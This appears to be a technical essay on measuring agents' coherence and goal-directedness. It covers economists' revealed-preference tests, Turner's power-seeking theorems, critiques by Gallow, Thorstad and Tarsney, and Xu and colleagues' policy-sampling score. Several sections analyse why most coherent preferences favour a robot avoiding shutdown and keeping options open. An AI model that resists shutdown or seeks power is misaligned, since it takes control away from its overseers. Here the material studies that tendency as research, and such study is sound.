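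If the policy is only guaranteed to come within some margin ε of the best achievable value, contradictory choices between X and Y imply that their values differ by at most ε, rather than that they are equal. For example, if the hall is worth 10 and the kitchen 9.5, a robot that always changes rooms never loses more than 0.5. Contradictory choices are therefore compatible with a goal for which those choices matter little. An investigator can conclude more from a contradiction if they know that the agent has a lot at stake in the choice.

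Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. He considers it easy to add chance to the effects of actions, but the proof fails completely if the agent is unsure which state it is in, because values for earlier states no longer make sense. A robot with a poor camera may go left from one spot and right from another because it saw different things, even though its destination hasn't changed. Most real agents see only part of their surroundings, so an investigator can't call two of an agent's choices contradictory without knowing what the agent had observed.

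### Whether to allow ties

The strictness of the test depends on whether the investigator allows final states to be equally good. Suppose there are n states, one step remains, and the agent can move from any state to any other or stay where it is. A policy assigns a next state to each of the n states, so there are nⁿ policies.

A policy passes if there is at least one final state it never chooses, because the investigator can make it optimal by giving those states value 0 and the rest value 1. A policy fails only if it chooses every state from somewhere, since every state would then have to be tied for best. There are n! such policies. If the investigator forbids ties, an optimal policy must choose the single best state from everywhere, so only the n constant policies pass.

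| States | Policies | Fail if ties count as preferences | Pass if ties count | Pass if the investigator forbids ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 96.2% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3,628,800 | 99.96% | one in a billion |

If ties are allowed, a random policy passes this test more easily as the number of states grows, whereas the cycle test gets harder to pass as the number of options grows. A random policy on ten states chooses about 6.5 different states on average, and it passes because the investigator can declare all of them equally good. Adding earlier steps doesn't make the test harder, because whatever the agent does earlier, it can still reach the best state on the last step.

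Forbidding ties makes the test very strict but also excludes reasonable goals. A robot whose goal is to finish in any room with a charger would fail if it went to whichever was closest. A compromise is to limit how many states may tie for first place. If at most two of the ten states may tie, 46,000 of the ten billion policies pass, or about one in 217,000. The investigator should choose the limit before seeing the behaviour, for the same reason as with the outcome space.

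Questionnaires have the same problem, because an agent that is indifferent between all the options may give any set of answers. The figures of 75%, 37.5% and so on apply only if every answer expresses a strict preference.

Letting the agent report ties solves that problem, but the investigator must then judge how often a random chooser would report one. Iida considers a scale on which people rate how much more important one item is than another. A random rating on this scale is a tie with probability 1/17, or 1/9 if people use only the odd numbers. One could also treat "better", "worse" and "equal" as equally likely. Under these three assumptions, a random chooser's answers about three options fit a ranking that allows ties about 70%, 66% and 48% of the time, respectively.

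### How economists grade violations

Economists who study consumers can use prices to separate strict preferences from ties. If someone buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper, they presumably prefer the one they bought. If the two baskets cost the same, they may be indifferent.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on apples and bananas:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
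|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $8 |

In each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket and had $2 left. So each basket appears strictly better than the other, which is a contradiction.

*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) sets out two versions of the general condition, which differ in how they treat ties. Basket x beats basket y if the shopper bought x when they could have afforded y, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. Under the strong axiom of revealed preference, two different baskets can't beat each other. The generalized axiom (GARP) allows this when they may be equally good. It requires only that, if x beats y, the shopper could not have bought x with money left over when they bought y. Some utility function explains a set of purchases if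 and only if they satisfy GARP.

A shopper fails the test with a single violation, however small. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argues that this is too strict, since nobody expects consumers to maximise anything exactly. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether a departure is large in economic terms, and he recommends an index that the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in 1967. The investigator picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts another basket as worse than the one bought only if it would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. At e = 1 this is the ordinary test. At e = 0.9, a basket that would have saved the shopper only 5% no longer counts as worse. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear.

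For the shopper above, the index is 0.8. Each week they spent $10 when a basket they seemed to like at least as much cost $8, so they wasted up to 20% of their money. An investigator can find the index by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. The data fail at e = 1, pass at 0.5, pass at 0.75 and fail at 0.875, so the index lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Ten tests narrow it to within about a thousandth. Varian suggests that allowing 5% waste is probably reasonable, though he says it depends on the problem.

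Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, measure inconsistency by counting purchases instead of money. They draw each purchase as a point, with an arrow from one point to another if the shopper chose the first basket when the second was affordable. They then look for the smallest number of points they can delete to remove every cycle. If ten purchases contain several cycles that all include the purchase from week 1, deleting that purchase leaves the other nine consistent.

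There may be more than one smallest set of deletions, and their program finds them all. For the shopper above, deleting either week removes the contradiction, so we cannot tell from the data which purchase was the mistake. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015), in *Consistent subsets*, call the original algorithm infeasible for larger data sets and offer faster methods. Dean and Martin report exact answers in under a second for cases that could not be solved before.

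The two indices can disagree. If someone makes one very wasteful purchase in a hundred, their Afriat index is low, but only one purchase has to be deleted to make the rest consistent. Many deletions may be needed for someone who constantly wastes a few cents, even though their Afriat index is close to 1. For an AI agent, the choice of index depends partly on the data, because Afriat's index requires prices or some other measure of what the agent gave up, while an investigator can count deletions or reversals for any set of choices.

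### Checking the test against random choices

Houtman and Maks report that several studies of national consumption data found hardly any violations, while studies of 250 households' food purchases found a small number for nearly every family. A test can find contradictions only where budgets partly overlap, with each allowing some purchases the other doesn't, so this difference does not by itself show that nations are more rational than families. If the shopper had $30 to spend in week 2 instead of $10, nothing they could buy with the whole sum would have been affordable in week 1, so the two weeks' purchases could not contradict each other. Andreoni and colleagues explain that this often happens in annual data because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

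Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced the standard check. The investigator simulates shoppers who pick at random among all the baskets that cost exactly their whole budget. The proportion who violate the axiom is the power of the test. In the two-week example, a random shopper contradicts themselves only if they buy fewer than 3⅓ apples in week 1 and fewer than 3⅓ bananas in week 2. Each has a probability of one third, so the power is 1/9, or about 11%, and passing the test would be very weak evidence of coherent preferences. Aizcorbe (1991), in *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, gives formulas for a minimum level of power that don't require simulation.

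Andreoni and colleagues apply the check to two laboratory experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner at various rates of exchange. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

| | Dividing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choosers who violate GARP | 75% | 91% |
| People who violate GARP | 9% | 44% |
| Random choosers with an Afriat index below 0.95 | 59% | 80% |
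| People with an Afriat index below 0.95 | 2% | 14% |

The people who chose gambles violated the axiom far more often than those who divided money, but they faced a harder test. People did much better than chance in both experiments.

In these figures, tolerating some waste makes passing weaker evidence of coherence but failing stronger evidence of random choice. When people divided money, 91% of them passed the exact test, compared with 25% of random choosers, so people passed about 3.6 times as often. If the test allows 5% waste, 98% of people and 41% of random choosers pass, and the ratio falls to 2.4. Random choosers fail the exact test about 8 times as often as people do, and the tolerant test about 30 times as often. The exact test is therefore better here for certifying that an agent is coherent, and the tolerant test is better for identifying random choosers.

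A weakness of Bronars's check is that real agents rarely choose uniformly at random. If the budgets overlap only in a region where nobody buys anything, random choosers will often contradict themselves and real people almost never will, even if they aren't maximising anything. Bronars's other two methods make the random choosers somewhat more realistic, for example by centring their choices on what people bought. With that change, the share of random choosers who violate GARP when dividing money falls from 75% to 44%.

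An investigator can also build artificial shoppers from real choices. Suppose a banana lover buys 2 apples and 4 bananas in week 1, then 2 apples and 6 bananas in week 2, while an apple lover buys 6 apples and 2 bananas, then 4 apples and 2 bananas. Neither shopper's choices contradict each other. But if the investigator draws each week's basket at random from the two bought that week, one of the four possible combinations is the contradictory pair from before, so the power is 25%, compared with 11% for uniformly random shoppers.

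This method has the opposite fault, since it mixes the choices of people who would never have chosen alike. Andreoni and colleagues refine it by drawing mostly from people whose other choices were similar. They acknowledge that no rule for how similar those people should be is clearly best. If the rule is too strict, the estimated power is just the violation rate already in the data, and if it is too loose, the estimate is too high. Someone testing a single program has no such population, and has to compare the program with random choices or randomly drawn policies.

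## Counting which coherent preferences favour keeping options open

Turner's 2021 result suggests a way to tell goals from arbitrary policies that pass a coherence test by luck. It relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same intermediate steps. For example, staying alive and keeping several plans available help with most goals. If most coherent preferences favour keeping options open, then an agent's doing so is some evidence that its preferences are coherent.

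### Relabelling the outcomes

Suppose a robot can either shut down now or stay on and choose whether to end the day in the kitchen or the hall. The three possible outcomes are off, kitchen and hall. An investigator who doesn't know what the robot prefers can still count how many preference orderings favour each choice. Turner counts by taking one ordering and swapping the outcomes' labels in every possible way.

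A permutation φ sends each outcome to an outcome, with no two going to the same one. Applied to a lottery L, it gives the lottery φ(L), in which φ(o) has the probability that o had in L. The permuted preference ordering ≽φ is then defined by

L ≽φ M exactly when φ(L) ≽ φ(M)

The orbit of an ordering is the set of all its permuted versions.

By Turner's lemma, if ≽ is VNM-coherent with utility function u, then ≽φ is also VNM-coherent, with a utility function that assigns u(φ(o)) to each outcome o. This follows from the expected utility of φ(L) under u. Each outcome o contributes its probability in L times u(φ(o)), so the total is the expected utility of L under the new function. The new function therefore ranks L against M exactly as u ranks φ(L) against φ(M).

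For example, let u assign 10 to off, 5 to kitchen and 0 to hall, and let φ map off to kitchen, kitchen to hall and hall to off. The new utilities are 5 for off, 0 for kitchen and 10 for hall.

Edouard Harris pointed out that Turner's first versions of the definition and lemma didn't match, because the definition led to a utility function with the permutation reversed. In the example, that function would assign 0 to off, 10 to kitchen and 5 to hall. The mistake makes no difference if φ only swaps two outcomes, because a swap is its own reverse. Harris noted that the main result still held, since it needs only a one-to-one match between relabelled orderings and relabelled utility functions.

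The utilities 10, 5 and 0 give an orbit of six:

| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | stay on |

Four of the six orderings favour staying on. The same holds for 10, 9 and 0, which form a different orbit because the middle outcome is now nearly as good as the best. Ties make an orbit smaller, so 10, 10 and 0 have only three orderings. One favours staying on and two are indifferent. In every orbit except the one where all outcomes are equally good, more orderings strictly favour staying on than shutting down.

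Turner had already helped to prove theorems of this kind about utility functions, and the lemma extends them to preferences. The utility functions that represent a coherent ordering differ only in scale and zero point, so any one of them can be used to represent it. Two different relabellings of u have the same highest and lowest values, so neither is a rescaling of the other, and they represent different orderings. The orbit of orderings therefore matches the orbit of utility functions one to one. If two thirds of the utility functions in an orbit favour staying on, so do two thirds of the orderings, and the converse also holds.

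### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the original theorems for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it follows an optimal policy for a reward function over states. They define the power of a state as the average, over some distribution of reward functions, of what an optimal agent could achieve from there:

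POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted sum of rewards available from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the sum into an amount per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, its power is 1/2, the average of such a number. If it is on and can settle permanently in either the kitchen or the hall, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

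The theorems depend on a symmetry in the environment: relabelling the states turns everything the agent could do after action a′ into part of what it could do after action a. In the robot's case, relabelling "off" as "kitchen" turns the only future after shutting down into one of the two futures after staying on. Each reward function that makes shutting down strictly better then has a relabelled partner that makes staying on strictly better. Reward functions that favour shutting down therefore can't be a majority in any orbit.

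How patient the agent is also matters. At γ = 0, only the next state counts, so if rewards have the same distribution in every state, shutting down is as likely to lead to the better next state as staying on. If the agent instead maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only where it ends up matters. Shutting down leaves it in one state forever, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown whenever the agent could settle in several other states instead.

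An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen if a lobby leads to three rooms but a side door leads to two of them more quickly, because an agent whose favourite room is one of those two does better to take the side door.

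The assumption that the agent acts optimally is also strong. Some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the person has the power to win. An agent with limited knowledge may sensibly choose a position with two options it can find over one with three it probably can't find. An investigator who counts options from a complete map of the environment could mistake that choice for a lack of interest in options.

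Turner later showed that the theorems apply beyond Markov decision processes, to any agent that chooses from a finite set of lotteries by expected utility, as VNM-coherent agents do.

### Recording what the agent does

Changing the outcome space can remove the tendency. Suppose the robot first decides whether to shut down. If it stays on, it presses a left button to go to the kitchen or a right button to go to the hall. If it shuts down, some mechanism still presses one of the buttons, but nothing happens.

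If the outcomes are the three end states, four orderings favour staying on and two favour shutting down, as before. But if the outcomes are histories that record actions, there are four: off-left, off-right, on-left and on-right. These have 24 strict orderings, and each history comes first in six of them, so twelve orderings favour shutting down and twelve favour staying on. Knowing only that the robot's preferences over these histories are coherent therefore doesn't help predict its first action.

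With more button presses the contrast grows. Suppose the robot makes the same first choice but then presses a button ten times, moving to the kitchen or the hall each time if it is on:

| What an outcome records | Outcomes after shutting down | Outcomes after staying on | Strict orderings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| the end state | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| the state after each press | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
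| each button pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

Turner found the same pattern in a similar example. Instrumental convergence was moderate for rewards over states, strong for utility functions over everything the agent observed, and absent for utility functions over actions and observations together. He concluded that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function of the last kind would look like random twitching. Shah's construction, which makes any policy optimal, also defines utility over actions and observations together.

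### Demski's proxy

Demski thought the debate over goal-directed AI had reached a stalemate between people who thought it mattered whether an AI was goal-directed and people who didn't. He hadn't known how to engage with the debate, partly because the idea of goal-directedness was so vague. He suggested that Turner's result provided a plausible formal proxy for the difference between goal-directed and not goal-directed. Most coherent preferences over end states lead to behaviour people expect of agents, such as avoiding shutdown, while coherent preferences over action histories mostly lead to behaviour that looks random. Demski wasn't sure how this should move the debate forward.

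One difficulty is that the proxy sorts classes of preferences, whereas an investigator usually wants to classify an agent. Suppose a robot prefers ending up in the kitchen to ending up in the hall, and the hall to being off. An investigator can describe these preferences over end states, or over button histories by giving each history the utility of its end state. The robot behaves the same either way, but most preferences over end states favour staying on, while preferences over button histories have no such tendency as a class.

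The robot is an unusual member of the second class because it is indifferent between off-left and off-right, which none of the 24 strict orderings allows. The proxy measures how a typical ordering over some outcome space behaves, and this robot's ordering isn't typical of orderings over histories.

Keeping options open is also different from having a goal. In two of the six orderings, the robot most prefers to be off, so shutting down at the first opportunity is the most direct way to pursue its goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

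Conversely, a preference can favour keeping options open without resembling any ordinary goal. Nearly all orderings of the 1,025 possible sequences of states in the table favour staying on. But a typical ordering has no discernible pattern, so after staying on, the robot would move between the kitchen and the hall as if tossing a coin at every step. The proxy classifies this robot as goal-directed because of its first choice, although its other ten choices look random.

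The count also treats all the orderings in an orbit as equally likely, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice. Developers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour. Suppose they train the robot to shut down on request, and in 90% of cases it ends up with one of the two orderings that put off at the top. It will then stay on in only 10% of cases, even though four of the six orderings favour staying on. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function that avoids bad power-seeking. That may be true, but counting permutations can't establish it, because it is a claim about training.

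### How much evidence option-keeping provides

An investigator can still use the count as evidence if they state their assumptions. Suppose one hypothesis is that the robot has a strict coherent ordering of three end states, with all six possible orderings equally likely, and the other is that it tosses a coin to decide whether to shut down. The robot stays on with probability 2/3 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so staying on favours coherence by a likelihood ratio of 4/3. Shutting down has a likelihood ratio of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, which favours the coin-toss hypothesis.

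If the robot stays on in ten independent problems of this kind, the ratio is (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18. An investigator who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 95% confident that the robot's preferences are coherent. If each problem is new, the result is equally strong evidence against noisy choice and against an arbitrary policy.

However, a coherent robot would stay on in all ten problems with a probability of only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Staying on in seven is much more typical, and gives a ratio of (4/3)⁷ × (2/3)³, or about 2.2. On average, the investigator would need around 50 problems to reach a ratio of 18.

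Problems with more options add only limited evidence of coherence. If staying on leads to a choice of k end states, a coherent robot stays on with probability k/(k+1). The likelihood ratio for coherence over the coin is then 2k/(k+1), which is always below 2. But with nine end states, a single decision to shut down is five times as likely from the coin as from a coherent robot.

Independence is the hardest assumption to justify. Posing the same problem ten times does no more to distinguish a strict ranking from an arbitrary policy than posing it once, because both would give the same answer each time.

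New problems may also share an outcome, since the same robot would presumably regard being off in much the same way in all of them. Suppose it has one utility for being off in all ten problems and a separate utility for each of the other twenty end states, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The probability that it stays on every time is then 27%, and the likelihood ratio is about 277 instead of 18.

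If the problems were independent, ten decisions to shut down would favour the coin over coherence by 58 to 1. But with a utility for being off that is shared across the problems, they favour coherence by 49 to 1, because a robot that strongly preferred to be off would behave this way. In that case most of the evidence comes from the robot's consistency, which favours coherence whether or not the robot keeps its options open.

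The result also depends on the outcome space. If the robot's preferences are about button histories, it stays on with probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and adding more problems won't distinguish the hypotheses.

### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any decision-maker with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training. Let p(B | θ) be the probability that the decision-maker brings about an outcome in the set B.

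The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A.

The main example is a position in Pac-Man where the player dies if it goes left and can reach a cherry or an apple if it goes right. If a utility function ranks death highest, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. These two swaps give n = 2, so at least twice as many utility functions favour survival as favour death.

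Some retargetable decision-makers have nothing like coherent preferences. One example in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random. But a "stubborn" decision-maker that always chooses death isn't retargetable.

The random picker is a problem for Demski's proxy because it survives two thirds of the time, as often as an agent with a randomly chosen coherent ordering. Survival therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. The ratio of 4/3 came from comparing coherent preferences with a coin toss between actions. Turner and Tadepalli liken choosing actions at random to turning a steering wheel at random, and choosing outcomes at random to driving to a random destination. Keeping options open is thus better evidence that an agent selects outcomes than that it has a stable ranking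 of them. That still seems worth knowing, since selecting outcomes is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

An agent's competence matters as well. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with many rooms, the player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. If an agent could reach any screen by step 1,000 and were rewarded only for the screen it ended on, it would leave the first room under most reward functions. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room under any reward function, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to the rooms outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, a weak agent may fail to keep its options open because it lacks the skill.

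Turner later had reservations about treating a reward function as the agent's goal. In 2022 he argued that rewards during training change the agent's internal workings, somewhat as a learning rate does, and need not become something the agent wants. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote, saying they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes what a trained agent pursues.

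This objection doesn't affect Turner's lemma, which applies to whatever preferences an agent has. But it does mean that counting reward functions alone can't predict how trained agents will behave. Even if most reward functions favour staying on, an investigator still has to find out what preferences training on them produces.

### What randomly chosen goals leave open

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rational choice then favours some actions over others. He finds three biases.

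The first is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome W for certain, outcome X for certain, or a coin toss between Y and Z, and its utilities for the four outcomes are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, and each certain outcome with probability about 35%. The coin toss is best less often because its expected utility is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single one.

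The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. If somebody replaced the robot's desires with random ones, it might later choose the kitchen even if it now ranks the hall higher. The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner's count.

Gallow doesn't find a bias towards survival, resources or technology as such. In particular decisions these may come with more choices, but they needn't. He adds that having more choices can itself be a disadvantage, because they take longer to consider and may make others resentful.

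He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Drawbacks matter in the robot example too: with three random utilities between 0 and 1, the robot prefers to stay on in 67% of cases, but this falls to 47% if staying on lowers its utility by 0.2.

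*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that an agent usually has several goals, so it may not seek something that would serve one of them at the expense of the others. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the theorems don't strongly support worries about existential risk.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He considers agents whose utility functions are drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions: relabelling outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and complete indifference does have probability zero. The first condition gives equal weight to the members of each orbit, as Turner does.

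Tarsney then defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about from a given position. He compares two positions, X and Y, in four ways:

| X gives more power than Y if | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | more likely X than Y |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the set that X offers | X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that a relabelled Y does, and others | at least as likely X as Y |
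| a relabelled Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the set that X offers | more likely X than Y |

"Strictly inside" means that the agent could shift a little probability between any outcomes and still get the resulting lottery from X. Since the agent isn't indifferent, one of these shifts is an improvement, so it chooses X with certainty in the second case. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get from Y to X.

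Many real choices don't fit any of the four comparisons, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. With three outcomes, his proof uses a choice between two positions, V and B. At V, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the others. At B, it can boost one outcome to a 3/5 chance, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the others.

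| Utilities of the three outcomes | Best expected utility at V | Best expected utility at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to prevent the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to promote the best. Relabelling the outcomes changes neither row, so every ordering in one orbit favours V and every ordering in the other favours B. An investigator who watches an agent choose between V and B must already know something about its goals to tell whether it kept its options open.

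Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want such power unless getting it required great sacrifices or the agent's prospects were already very good. In a world like the present one, where no agent can hope for so much control and seeking power is risky, he expects instrumental convergence to predict much less. He also says he has not argued that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals.

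## Comparing a policy with randomly drawn policies

When a robot stays on although it could have shut down, the likelihood ratio in favour of coherent preferences is only 4/3, partly because it is based on a single decision. Someone who knows the robot's whole policy can calculate a similar ratio for all its decisions at once. This ratio is the probability of the policy if the robot perfectly pursued a randomly chosen goal, divided by its probability if each action were chosen at random.

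*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) proposed this ratio as a measure of coherence. Ngo had argued in 2019 against using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) then presented the ratio as a measure of goal-directedness and tried it on a taxi game and a language model.

### The ratio in a house with two rooms

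Uniform policy sampling (UPS) draws an action for each state of a Markov decision process, with every action equally likely. The result is an arbitrary policy. Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws each reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards, at random if there are several. The score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

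If there are N policies, each has probability 1/N under UPS, so G(π) is N times the probability of π under URS. The average of G over all N policies is therefore 1. Some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others, so G can distinguish between policies even though, as Shah points out, every policy is optimal for some reward function.

Suppose a robot is in a house with a kitchen and a hall, and at each step it can stay where it is or switch rooms. It has four possible policies: settle in the kitchen (stay there, and switch if in the hall), settle in the hall, always stay, and always switch. Each has probability 1/4 under UPS.

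If the rewards are on states, each room gives the robot a fixed reward for every step it spends there. When the kitchen's reward is higher, the only optimal policy is to settle in the kitchen, as long as the robot gives future rewards any weight. Each room has the higher reward half the time, so settling in the kitchen and settling in the hall each have probability 1/2 under URS and score 2. The other two policies are never optimal and score 0.

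If the rewards are on transitions, there are four rewards: one for staying in the kitchen, one for staying in the hall, and one for moving in each direction. With a discount rate of γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so in each room the robot takes the larger of two random rewards. All four policies are therefore equally likely, and each scores 1.

As γ approaches 1, only the average reward per step matters. Let a and b be the rewards for staying in each room, and m the average of the rewards for the two moves. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so they can run from 0 to 1. Always switching is optimal when m is larger than both a and b, which for a given m has probability m². The mean of m² is the square of m's mean plus m's variance, 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24, so always switching scores 4 × 7/24 = 7/6. The two settling policies split the remaining probability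 of 17/24 equally, so each scores 17/12. Always staying scores 0, because a robot that starts in the worse room gets a higher average reward by moving to the better one and staying there, however low the reward for that single move.

The same calculation works for discount rates in between:

| Policy | Rewards on states | Rewards on transitions, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
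| settle in the kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| settle in the hall | 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| always switch | 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| always stay | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0 |

The choice between states and transitions matters for the same reason as the choice of outcome space. A robot that always switches scores worse than random if goals are about where it is, but slightly better than random if they can be about moving around. An investigator has to decide whether patrolling the house counts as a possible goal before interpreting the score.

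The score also works only for agents that look beyond their next reward. With rewards on transitions and γ = 0, URS and UPS produce the same distribution of policies, so no amount of data would distinguish short-sighted agents from arbitrary policies. Xu and his co-authors argue loosely that short-sighted policies will get low scores because each is unlikely under URS. If a policy takes an action only for its immediate reward, they reason, many other policies take the same action and do equally well there. But each of those policies is also unlikely under UPS. In the two-room house, agents that maximise only their next reward follow each of the four policies equally often, so their average score is a neutral 1.

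Scores from different environments aren't comparable. Suppose a house has ten rooms instead of two, and the robot can move directly from any room to any other. With rewards on states, the policy of settling in one particular room has probability 1/10 under URS and 1 in 10 billion under UPS, so it scores a billion. This robot is no more single-minded than the one that scored 2, but its score is higher because the larger house allows many more policies.

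### Estimating the score with a classifier

For most environments, nobody can calculate these probabilities directly. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, so a policy with a score of 10 would be the optimal one for about one reward function in 105,000. Xu and his co-authors therefore turn the question round. They flip a fair coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and train a classifier to guess which method produced the policy. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier's answer p for a policy π is

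p = P(URS | π) = ½·P(π | URS) / [½·P(π | URS) + ½·P(π | UPS)]

The halves cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by P(π | UPS) gives p = G/(G + 1), and solving for G gives

G(π) = p / (1 − p) = P(URS | π) / (1 − P(URS | π))

Suppose an investigator draws 200 policies for the two-room house by each method, with rewards on states. About 100 of the URS policies and 50 of the UPS policies will settle in the kitchen. The classifier should therefore give such a policy p = 100/150 = 2/3, so p/(1 − p) = 2, as before. If the training set had three times as many URS policies as UPS policies, p/(1 − p) would be three times too high, and the investigator would have to divide it by three.

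A real classifier only approximates p, and when p is close to 1, small errors in p cause large errors in the score. An output of 0.99 gives a score of 99, while 0.999 gives 999. Xu and Rivera therefore suggest splitting the comparison into smaller steps, using intermediate ways of drawing policies, and multiplying the ratios from each step.

A classifier can also give a policy the wrong score because it often receives only a few of the policy's features. It then estimates the average score of all policies that share those features. In the two-room house with rewards on states, suppose the only feature is whether the robot stays put in at least one room. This is true of every URS policy and three quarters of UPS policies, which gives a score of 4/3. The classifier assigns that score to the policy of always staying, whose true score is 0.

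### Sparse rewards and imperfect agents

URS treats every reward function as equally simple. Xu, Ngo and Soto also wanted a version that favours simple goals. They used sparsity as a crude substitute for a general penalty on complexity, since a reward function with few nonzero entries can be specified more briefly. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) draws a number k between 1 and the number of transitions, puts random rewards on k randomly chosen transitions, leaves the rest at or near zero, and picks an optimal policy. An investigator can use USS in place of URS in the formula for G. They can also divide a policy's probability under USS by its probability under URS to gauge how sparse its rewards are likely to be, given that it is optimal for some reward function.

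How sparse the rewards are can change the ranking of policies. Suppose exactly one of the four transitions in the two-room house has a reward, drawn between −1 and 1, and ties are broken at random. Then the settling policies score 1 each, always switching scores 1.5 and always staying scores 0.5. Always switching scores highest because it is the only optimal policy when either of the two moves has a positive reward, whereas settling in the kitchen is the only optimal policy only when staying there has a positive reward. With rewards on all four transitions and a high discount rate, the settling policies scored higher. Xu and his co-authors say they are uncertain how to choose the sparsity in a principled way.

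Real agents are never exactly optimal, so one proposal is to include policies that come close by drawing a percentage m, with high values more likely, and then sampling a policy that earns m% of the best possible reward. For example, suppose rewards on the two rooms lie between 0 and 1, γ is close to 1, and a policy counts if it earns at least 90% of the maximum from either starting room. If the worse room's reward is at least 90% of the better one's, which happens in a tenth of cases, all four policies count. If it is between 80% and 90%, always switching still counts because it earns the average of the two rewards. When the investigator picks at random among the policies that count, the settling policies each score 1.8, always switching scores 0.3, and always staying scores 0.1. The tolerance gives imperfect policies some credit but brings every score closer to 1.

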